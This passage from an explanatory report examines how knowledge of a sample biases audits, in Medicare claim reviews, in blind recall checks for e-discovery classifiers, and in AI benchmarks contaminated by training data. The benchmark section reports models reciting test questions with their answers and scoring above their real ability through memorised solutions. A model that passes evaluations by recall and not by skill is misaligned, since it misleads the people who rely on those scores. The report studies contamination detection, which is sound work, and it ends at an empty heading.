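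Only sampled claims get this second look, but such repairs don't necessarily bias the estimate. If a doctor treated the patient and can truthfully confirm her note, she could have done the same for most unsampled claims. The sample then still fairly estimates how many payments would stand if she had the same opportunity with every claim. An invented note does bias the estimate, because it makes an unjustified payment look justified while similar payments outside the sample remain unjustified. The same rules apply to the contractors that measure Medicare's overall error rate, so invented notes could also make that rate look too low.

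Under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, it is a federal crime to knowingly falsify a record with the intent to obstruct or influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Honestly labelled late entries and innocent mistakes aren't offences under that test. The sample statement that CMS offers to doctors includes a warning that falsifying, omitting or concealing a material fact may lead to administrative, civil or criminal liability. Contractors must refer suspected fraud to a specialist investigator.

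### How a provider can challenge the extrapolation

A provider can dispute the decision on each sampled claim, and because the sample result is extrapolated, winning one appeal can reduce the total bill. The provider can also dispute whether the contractor should have extrapolated. CMS's *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005) implemented a limit on extrapolation that Congress had added to the Social Security Act. The current version, summarised in the Federal Bar Association's *CMS Makes Significant Changes in Statistical Sampling Methodology for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), requires contractors to use sampling when they find a sustained or high level of payment error, and allows it when they have tried to teach the provider to bill correctly and the errors have continued.

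The provider can then attack the sampling method. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, wrote in a 2019 article that CMS's new guidance gave providers more opportunity to examine how a contractor had drawn and used its sample. But the Federal Bar Association cautioned that failing to follow the guidelines strictly will not always defeat a contractor's extrapolation. A minor departure from the manual may leave the sample random, but the departures in Duran changed who was in the sample.

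### What a court or agency can do

The mildest response is to give suspect evidence less weight. In a case against the retailer 99 Cents, the California Court of Appeal (2020) held that a judge can do this, or disregard the evidence entirely, when a company has obtained statements from its employees by coercion or other abuse. It found that the trial judge had not realised how carefully the company's declarations needed to be examined. The case was about pressure on witnesses, not advance knowledge of a sample, but the same approach would suit a medical note that appears only after a request for records. However, the judge has to guess how much less weight to give the evidence.

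A judge could more systematically apply the auditors' worst-case rule for items they can't test. If all four people who left the sample in Duran had been counted as exempt, at most 80 percent of the original sample would have had valid claims. Lawyers would then gain nothing by persuading people with weak claims to leave. The bank proposed the more precise solution of making anyone who left the sample testify anyway.

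Excluding the sample is the stronger remedy, and Duran is the clearest precedent for it where one side could influence a sample after learning its members. The Supreme Court asked whether the sample was representative and its results reliable enough for a fair trial. To overturn a verdict, an appeal court must also find a reasonable chance, even if it is 50% or less, that the errors affected the verdict. Duran doesn't settle whether the departures alone would have met this test, because the court considered them together with the small sample and the excluded evidence.

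If a court throws out an estimate, a new sample can replace it, as the PCAOB's replacement inspections did at KPMG. Duran recommends a new draw after suspicious departures but does not set a separate test for when a judge must order one. When an appeal overturns a contractor's sampling method, the CMS manual gives a new review with a valid sample as one option. Neither source covers what to do if the new sample also leaks. In a class action, the judge would have to close the class before the draw, or the same thing could happen again.

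Judges can also try to prevent improper departures. In *Hernandez v. Vitamin Shoppe*, a California Court of Appeal case, a lawyer wrote to class members urging them to leave a settlement and hire him for another lawsuit, and the trial court issued orders about his letters. He was trying to recruit clients, not to influence a sample, but judges who can respond to such letters could also look into telephone calls like those Lewis described.

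An adverse inference is an assumption that missing or altered evidence would have hurt the party responsible. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) allows this inference for lost electronic evidence only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of that evidence. The US Supreme Court set a related rule that does not require bad intent in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), which the Duran court discussed at length. If an employer kept poor records of working hours, employees who have proved that it owes them overtime need only give a reasonable estimate of the amount, which the employer must then disprove. *Mt. Clemens* concerned missing records, not a known sample, and the Duran court refused to apply that relaxed standard to the question of whether the bank owed overtime at all.

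Punishment requires the most proof, because a prosecutor has to show what somebody did and why. KPMG paid a penalty over the leaked inspection lists, but the individuals' criminal convictions were later thrown out. The threat of prosecution may discourage a clinic from inventing notes, but it would probably not have helped in Duran, where the judge allowed officers to leave the class and lawyers may advise their clients to leave. Punishment also does not correct the estimate. If a contractor catches a clinic forging five notes, it can count those five claims as errors, but it still needs another sample to estimate the overpayment unless it knows that it has found every forgery.

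## Court-ordered document searches and blind checks of a classifier

In a large lawsuit, a party can distort the results of a sample without altering any document, because its own lawyers usually judge whether the sampled documents are relevant. If the lawyers know how the search software classified a document, they may lean towards the same answer.

### How lawyers search a million documents

Each side in a US lawsuit can ask the other for documents on particular subjects. The side that receives the request, called the producing party, must search its emails and files and hand over the documents that match, except privileged material such as legal advice. Reading everything would usually cost too much, so the producing party often starts by excluding every document that contains none of the chosen search terms.

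A classifier can then sort the rest. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) recommend continuous active learning, a name they have trademarked. The classifier learns from a few relevant examples and ranks all the other documents by likely relevance. Reviewers read and label the top-ranked documents, and the classifier learns from their labels and ranks the remainder again. This repeats until hardly any of the top-ranked documents are relevant, and the party then discards the rest unread.

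Searchers are poor judges of how much they have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which Grossman and Cormack summarise, lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 percent.

That percentage is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Elusion is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. Elusion can be low even when a search finds no relevant documents. If 1 percent of a collection is relevant and a party discards the whole collection, elusion is 1 percent and recall is zero.

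### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, buyers of chicken accuse producers of conspiring to raise prices. The Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018) set out how each party had to check its search. Grossman helped oversee the process as special master, a court-appointed expert.

Once a party believes that it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it draws 3,000 at random from two or three piles:

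| Pile | Sample if the party used a classifier | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review marked as relevant | 500 | 500 |
| Documents a human reviewer marked as not relevant | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents the classifier excluded from human review | 2,000 | none |

The party mixes these documents into one sample and gives it to an expert, who should be an attorney familiar with the requests and the issues in the case. She must not know which pile a document came from or how anyone coded it earlier. But the order allows the party to choose an attorney who worked on the original review, so she may remember some of the documents. She also works for the party whose search she is checking.

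The other side and the special master then receive a table listing each of the 3,000 documents with its pile and the expert's decision, an estimate of recall, and copies of any relevant, non-privileged documents that the search missed. If the rejected piles still hold a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party must continue searching and, where warranted, repeat the check. Under the order, estimated recall of about 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate.

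### From sample counts to recall

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents left after applying search terms. Its reviewers marked 50,000 as relevant and 50,000 as not relevant, and its classifier discarded the other 900,000. The expert finds 400 relevant documents in the first sample of 500, 60 in the second, and 40 in the 2,000 from the classifier's discard pile. Scaling each count up to its pile gives

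- found: 50,000 × 400/500 = 40,000
- wrongly rejected by reviewers: 50,000 × 60/500 = 6,000
- wrongly discarded by the classifier: 900,000 × 40/2,000 = 18,000

estimated recall = 40,000 / (40,000 + 6,000 + 18,000) = 62.5 percent

Only 2 percent of the documents the classifier rejected are relevant (the elusion rate), but it rejected so many that this amounts to 18,000 relevant documents. Sampling error in that count alone means recall could be anywhere from about 57 to 68 percent.

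Suppose the expert can see which documents the classifier discarded, and marks the borderline ones as irrelevant. Each relevant document in that sample stands for 450 in the pile, so each one the expert marks as irrelevant lowers the estimate of missed documents by 450.

| Relevant discarded documents that the expert dismisses | Relevant ones she counts | Estimated elusion | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
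| None | 40 | 2.0% | 62.5% |
| A quarter | 30 | 1.5% | 67.2% |
| Half | 20 | 1.0% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters | 10 | 0.5% | 79.2% |

Twenty decisions out of 3,000 are enough to lift estimated recall into the order's 70 to 80 percent range, even though the company has found no more documents. In the formula for a leak, k is 1 and r is the share that she dismisses, so a larger sample would not remove the bias. She may also tend to accept documents marked as relevant. If she accepts 450 of those instead of 400, and dismisses half of the relevant documents that the classifier discarded, estimated recall reaches 75 percent.

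Hiding where each document came from prevents this. A blind expert can still be strict, but if she rejects half of the relevant documents in every pile, the numerator and denominator are both halved and the estimate stays at 62.5 percent. Strictness may help the company somewhat, because borderline documents are probably more common among those the search missed.

The other side can't easily detect a lenient expert, because it receives copies of the missed documents she considers relevant but not of those she dismisses. The dismissed documents appear in the table only as control numbers and codes. Blinding therefore matters more than it would if the other side could read the whole sample.

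In the model protocol that Grossman and Cormack published two years later, the expert must also see the documents in random or arbitrary order and must not see the classifier's scores, because the order or the scores could reveal a document's origin. They also added a sample of 1,600 documents that search terms had excluded. The Broiler Chicken order assumed that the collection was complete after the search terms were applied, so its recall estimate does not account for relevant documents lost at that stage. If the company's search terms had caught only 70 percent of the relevant documents, the recall of the whole search would be about 44 percent instead of 62.5. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators who suggest testing only the classifier, because recall covers everything the party did to find documents.

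### How far reviewers disagree

Even an expert's blind judgments are an imperfect standard for checking a classifier. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) collected several measurements of overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. If both reviewers mark the same number of documents, each marks only about 27 to 52 percent of the documents the other marks. When a state archivist judged the same documents at different times, the overlap between his own judgments ranged from 0.602 to 0.806.

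The 2020 chapter by Grossman and Cormack gives a higher limit, about 70 percent, for the agreement to expect between two equally competent teams. On either estimate, an honest check of a good search will usually produce a recall estimate well below 100 percent. A much higher figure may mean that the check was not independent, or that the party handed over a lot of irrelevant material. One airline in a price-fixing case achieved 97 percent recall, but five out of six documents it produced were irrelevant.

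Grossman and Cormack give an extreme example of a check that is not independent. If a party takes one reviewer's decisions, changes 30 percent of the relevant ones to "not relevant", and uses the original decisions as the standard, recall is 70 percent. Against an independent reviewer's decisions, it would be at most 70 percent of 70 percent, or 49 percent.

They also consider it well established that knowing which pile a document came from influences reviewers, whatever their motives. They cite six studies, some about the order in which reviewers see documents, but give no figure for the effect on recall. Nobody seems to have had comparable experts judge the same documents with and without the classifier's decision in view, which would be the equivalent of the split-specimen experiments in medical laboratories. So the direction of the bias is fairly clear, but its size in real cases is unknown.

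Disagreement between reviewers matters less when researchers only want to rank search methods. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, found no evidence that differences between reviewers or selection bias had changed the order of methods in a large public evaluation. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, recommend using recall for such comparisons. They mix blind judgements into the review itself to compare the classifier with what people would have found by reading every document. They tried this in litigation over the collapse of a large insurer, and add that validation in lawsuits seldom meets the condition of independence.

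In a recent comparison for the law firm Redgrave, Keeling and colleagues tested two products from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. They reported 87.7 percent recall for aiR, which uses a large language model, and 64.4 percent for an older classifier. Both figures depend on the judgment of one expert, who read 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant, so a different reviewer could have produced different results.

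Cormack and Grossman found that the two figures measured different things. For the older classifier, a document counted as found only if junior lawyers had also marked it as relevant, and they had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert accepted. No such filter applied to aiR. Recall was 59.5 percent for aiR and 64 percent for the classifier with the filter on both, and 88 percent and 97.2 percent without it. The classifier scored higher in both cases, but its process required people to read 34,409 of the documents. Cormack and Grossman have an interest in the result because they hold a patent on a competing method, but their objection to the comparison is sound.

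### Cost, proportionality and the choice of method

At 50 documents an hour, an attorney needs 60 hours to check 3,000 documents, which is a small cost in a national antitrust case but a large one in an ordinary dispute. Under the Broiler Chicken order, a party could object that the sample was disproportionate, first to the other side and then to the special master. General complaints about burden had little success with the court. In July 2018 Agri Stats, a defendant, argued that it should not have to search 12 people's older files because it had run similar searches for a government investigation. The court found that Agri Stats had not made even a threshold showing of undue burden, according to K&L Gates' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*.

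Roitblat (2022) points out in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* that the federal rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one. A party is generally free to choose its own reasonable method, and the Broiler Chicken order largely respected that freedom by testing the result whether the party used a classifier or human readers. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) were not surprised that the protocol attracted so much attention, since it touched on the more contentious issue of whether a party must reveal its validation samples and coding decisions.

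Courts outside the United States have also left the choice largely to the parties. In December 2025 the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. The tribunal had in mind software that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks.

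### Searches by large language models

LinkedIn went further in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. In May 2026 it told the plaintiffs that aiR's relevance decisions would be final for 204,444 documents. The tool compares each document with written instructions and needs no labelled examples. People would check samples from each category that aiR assigned. The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of aiR's decisions as final, but they asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers.

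Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on 30 June. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that she did so because LinkedIn had already disclosed what the parties' protocol required, and because courts disfavour "discovery on discovery" unless the other side can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. She also refused to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned, which would have totalled several terabytes.

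The second reason puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because only LinkedIn has the discarded documents and can measure elusion. ComplexDiscovery suggests that a party in their place check what it received against other sources for missing people or email threads. That can expose a missing email if somebody else kept a copy, but not a memo that never left the company. Even if LinkedIn had disclosed its elusion estimate, the plaintiffs would also have needed to know the size of the discard pile and whether the people checking it could see aiR's decisions.

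Parties can avoid this problem by agreeing on the figures beforehand. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright case in the same district, the parties negotiated a protocol that Magistrate Judge Robert Illman adopted. It requires logs of the instructions given to the AI, sampling of the discard pile at 95 percent confidence, and elusion of no more than 3 percent, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol* (2026). According to the podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger, the parties must also report recall and precision (the share of documents marked relevant that really are), and the margin of error is plus or minus 2 percentage points.

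The requirement to report recall is more useful than the limit on elusion. The hypothetical company above would meet the 3 percent limit even though it missed more than a third of its relevant documents. A margin of 2 percentage points is also wide compared with a limit of 3 percent.

Another California order let the opponent check the relevance decisions itself. In June 2025, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court allowed Uber to review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, learn which items their lawyers had marked as relevant, and dispute the rest, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. The court acknowledged that the producing party traditionally makes these decisions. Uber could see items the plaintiffs' lawyers had not marked as relevant, which the Broiler Chicken protocol does not let an opponent do. But Uber's lawyers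 also knew how the other side had marked each item, and they had a reason to favor the opposite answer.

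## AI benchmarks whose questions were in the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score AI systems. In audit terms, the questions are the sample, and the population is all the work of that kind people might give the system. KPMG needed insiders to obtain its inspection list, but a developer can acquire a published benchmark without anyone intending it. When test questions or answers are in a model's training data, researchers call this contamination.

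### How test questions reach a model

Developers train language models on huge collections of text and code, much of it copied automatically from the web. Public benchmarks are also on the web, often with their answers, and people repost the questions in articles, forums and code repositories. Sometimes the answers were online before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, consists of bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects, and many developers train models on those projects' code.

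Developers commonly try to keep benchmark questions out of training data by deleting text that shares too many word sequences with a benchmark (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations (Singh, 2026, *LeakScale*). Benchmark makers can also add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers recognise and exclude the benchmark's files, but this fails if somebody copies a question without the marker.

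The formula for a leak, p(1 − kr), still applies, where p is the model's error rate on new questions, k is the share of the benchmark in its training data, and r is the share of errors on that part that the exposure prevents. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of new questions right, half the benchmark was in its training data, and recall prevents half of the errors there. The model will score 70 percent, and a reader can't tell from the score that 10 of those points came from recall.

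The size of r depends on what the training data contained. A question without its answer usually helps the model only a little, although someone may have used it to write a solution for the model to learn from. Including the answer helps more. A near copy, such as the same problem with different names and numbers, can also help.

Singh measured the effect of training on answers and near copies in a controlled experiment. He built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible values. Only a private list showed which value was correct, so a model without the list could only guess and got about 25 percent right. He trained pairs of add-on modules for two language models. One module in each pair learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so he could compare results on every task with and without exposure to its answer.

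Exposure raised accuracy on the original tasks by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 when he changed their structure but kept the same logic. By the formula, r on the original tasks was only about 4 to 14 percent, even though the training data repeated each answer dozens of times. That range is specific to his modules and settings, so it can't be used to correct a commercial model's score. But the gains on the reworded tasks show that exposure to answers can raise a score even when the wording of the test is new.

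### A fresh sample of arithmetic problems

GSM8k is a public set of about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024, developers of the best models were reporting scores above 95 percent. To find out how much of such scores came from recall, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI obtained a fresh sample of problems, as an auditor does after a leak, and called it GSM1k.

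A benchmark has no larger stock of unused questions, so the team had to pay people to write new ones. The writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote original problems that needed a given number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every quality check. The team removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

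The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new set may have been slightly easier. The team also tested two old models whose training data predated GSM8k, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This check is weak for at least one of them, the largest version of GPT-2, because it solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in either set and would have shown almost no gap even if one set had been much harder.

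| Model | Score on GSM8k | Score on GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
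| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less consistently. The scores of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped.

The family patterns are more reliable than any single model's result. The 95% interval for Yi-6B-Chat's drop runs from about 4 to 12 points, and the results depended on the wording of the prompt. With a different prompt, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and Phi-3 Medium did about half a point better on the new problems.

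Zhang and colleagues offered two explanations for the leading models' good results. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become so good at arithmetic that prior exposure to the questions no longer mattered. The researchers leaned towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for that model alone.

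Strong models also show a small gap because they make few errors that recall could prevent, as was the case at the HIV laboratories. Math-Shepherd got 17.4 percent of the old problems wrong and 24.6 percent of the new ones, so kr was about 0.29. GPT-4o got 7.1 percent of the new problems wrong, so the same kr would have produced a gap of about 2 points, roughly the margin of error for a comparison of this size. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o's score was close to its real ability on such problems, but it doesn't show that the old problems were absent from its training data.

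Even the models whose scores dropped most could do some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by about 6 points, but it still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to be assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. Base models normally continue in the same format, so extra questions were expected. But when tested on GSM8k, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out the next questions in the real test, in order and with the reference answers. It also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of the original questions.

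The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and its reference answer. They then recomputed each score with every leaked question marked wrong. Auditors apply the same worst-case rule to items they can't test. The last column of the table instead excludes the leaked questions and shows the share of the others that the model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Share ERNIE wrote out | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
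|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

The worst-case rule reduced ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 percent and moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's only 1.3. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, mostly in programming.

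The worst-case scores are only a lower bound on ability. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25 percent, well above the 14.2 in the table. The last column isn't a good estimate either, because a model that can write out most of a test was probably trained on the rest of it too. Neither calculation shows what ERNIE would score on new questions. The experiment also doesn't show how the questions got into the training data, or whether anyone at Baidu knew.

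The same researchers repeated two studies of finished assistants, with less conclusive results. In one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on programming tasks graded by hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, it mentioned rules that were in those tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. Some of these could be good guesses. In the published example, the model listed the ranges of the four voices in a Bach-style chorale, which most harmony textbooks give.

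The other study changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Both drops are much larger than any on GSM1k. But the changes may have made the tasks harder, and the scores alone don't show whether the models did worse for that reason or because a memorised solution no longer worked.

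### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from reported bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, together with the fixes that programmers had written. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and must produce a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI found that many of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

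In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 26, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

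The 59.4 percent can't be extrapolated to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a strong model struggled with them, and faulty tests should be more common among such tasks. The audit does establish that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, are faulty. If no correct solution could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

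OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software the task was about, had added this setting around version 4.1. This is knowledge of Django's release notes rather than of the benchmark, but it still gave the model part of the answer.

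To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the task and its solution, and tried to get the other model to reproduce details that model had not been given. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details itself. All three models being questioned reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI did not publish the share of the 500 tasks for which this worked, so k remains unknown.

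### Why the two faults don't cancel out

A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model's score too low, while training on the solutions makes it too high. These errors interact. One SWE-bench task required a new function, and its tests accepted only the name get_annotation, which appeared nowhere in the description. A good programmer would probably choose another name and fail, but a model that had memorised the original fix would pass. Memorisation can therefore raise scores most on faulty questions, because ability alone is rarely enough to answer them.

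Suppose 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, so that a model can pass them only by recalling their solutions from training. Model A has no contamination and solves 90 percent of the other 418 tasks, or 376. Model B solves only 80 percent of them, or 334, but recalls the solutions to 41 of the faulty tasks, for a total of 375. Both models score about 75 percent, although A is better at programming. Removing the faulty tasks would reveal the difference here, but it would not help if B had also memorised solutions to sound tasks.

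### EVMbench

A newer benchmark, EVMbench, had both problems from the start, according to a review by the security company OpenZeppelin (2026). OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released the benchmark on 18 February 2026 to test whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. It contains 120 weaknesses from 40 security audits. OpenZeppelin, which audits smart contracts itself, published its objections less than two weeks after the release.

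Most of the 40 audits were public contests from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin says the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 ran to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025, so both models had probably trained on many of the reports. EVMbench blocks web access during the test, which stops an agent from looking up a report but not from having trained on it. Its canary string can help only with future models. OpenZeppelin based its argument only on dates, and did not get any model to recite a report or measure how much the exposure affected scores.

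To avoid contaminated material, OpenZeppelin's researchers examined the audits from after August 2025. They considered at least four of the "high severity" weaknesses in those audits invalid. One supposedly let a customer cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the second attempt fails because the contract erases the owner's address at the first cancellation and refuses to cancel an order that has no owner. Another relied on a number wrapping round to a huge value when it fell below zero, which the version of the programming language used there does not allow.

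An agent that correctly ignores these four would lose credit for missing them. If all 120 weaknesses count equally, it would lose about 3 percentage points, which is enough to reorder closely matched agents but not to make a weak agent look strong. It is more awkward that the errors were among the newest items. Those items are the least likely to be in the training data, but other specialists have also had the least time to dispute them.

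The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* reports that BlockSec, another security company, tested 26 combinations of models and supporting software on a fresh sample of 22 real attacks. None of the attempts to exploit the weaknesses succeeded, whereas EVMbench's headline success rate was 72 percent. The gap is weak evidence of contamination, because BlockSec did not match the difficulty of the two sets as Zhang and colleagues had, and a real attack on a working system may be much harder to reproduce than a weakness in a curated test. The sample was also small. Even with a true success rate of 13 percent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes in 22 cases. BlockSec and OpenZeppelin both sell security services, and OpenZeppelin was developing its own AI tools, so neither was a disinterested critic.

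### Detecting contamination with new questions

An auditor with the training data can search it for the test questions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose enough for this, even when they publish the model. Outsiders therefore usually have to examine the model's behavior, either by comparing its scores on old and new questions or by looking for traces of the test in its output.

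Comparing a model's scores on the old and new questions shows how far the benchmark score overstates its ability, provided that the two sets are equally hard and nothing in the training data helps with the new one. A harder new set can make an uncontaminated model appear to have cheated, and an easier one can hide contamination. Several Claude and Gemini models did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8k. This fits the human results and suggests that GSM1k may be slightly easier, in which case the drops measured for other models are slightly too small.

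The other assumption fails when the new questions resemble the old ones too closely. In Singh's experiment, exposure raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma model by 10.7 points on the original database tasks and by 10.3 on reworded versions. Comparing only the two scores would have put the effect of contamination at less than half a point. A model whose developer trained it on thousands of practice problems in the style of GSM8k could pass the GSM1k comparison for a similar reason. If its skill extends to all such arithmetic problems, the pass is valid for that population, but it becomes a false pass when people take the score as evidence of mathematical reasoning in general.

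### Detecting contamination from the model's output

Researchers can also use a statistical test for contamination, which doesn't require writing new questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8k, on the theory that models assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

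The exceptions show why exposure to test questions and its effect on scores need to be considered separately. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8k problems in their training data, and the models assigned the test a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd assigned the test a fairly low probability, yet its score dropped by 7.2 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a second model, which graded Math-Shepherd's reasoning during training, passed on information about the correct solutions.

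Commercial services often hide these probabilities, so Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, designed a test that needs only the text the model returns. They give the model the start of a passage from the suspected dataset and ask for the next token (a word or part of a word). Then they ask again with three similar passages from the same dataset placed before it. The extra passages usually improve the prediction if the model was not trained on the dataset, but if it has memorised the passage, they tend to disrupt a prediction that was already correct.

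The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

score = number that got worse / (number that got worse + number that improved)

In a patent text that was in one model's training data, the extra passages made 11 predictions worse and improved 2, for a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, which the model could not have been trained on, the extra passages made 1 prediction worse and improved 10, for a score of 0.09. Predictions change at only about one position in ten, so the researchers choose 16 promising positions in each of 100 documents. At two requests per position, the test takes 3,200 requests, which an outsider can afford.

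In about 95 percent of comparisons on 11 open models with known training data, the test gave a higher score to a dataset that was in the training data than to one that was not. Three rival methods did so in 56 to 73 percent of comparisons.

Part of that success may come from other differences between the texts being compared. Text that a model has certainly not been trained on has to be newer than the model, and it may differ in other ways too. One comparison used posts from the website Stack Exchange and arithmetic problems from GSM8k, which are easy to tell apart. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in subject alone would hardly explain why relevant context makes predictions worse. That is reasonable, but the comparison would be stronger if the two texts were of the same kind. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also names flawed evaluations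 as an obstacle to progress in this kind of detection.

The method mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the passage, so the right token appeared only about 1 percent of the time. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, older datasets scored close to material from 2026. MMLU, a widely copied set of exam questions, scored no higher than the new material on any of the five models. The models may still have been trained on it. A strong model predicts familiar text so well that extra passages change very few predictions, so the score depends on a handful of cases.

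The most convincing evidence that a model was trained on a test is that it can recite the questions, as with ERNIE and SWE-bench, because a model doesn't reproduce a long question with its misspelling by chance. But a model may have learned from a test without being able to recite it, and developers can train assistants not to repeat memorised text. Failure to recite a question is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw it, and if a researcher removes only the questions that a detector flags, the remaining ones may still be contaminated.

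### Replacing the questions

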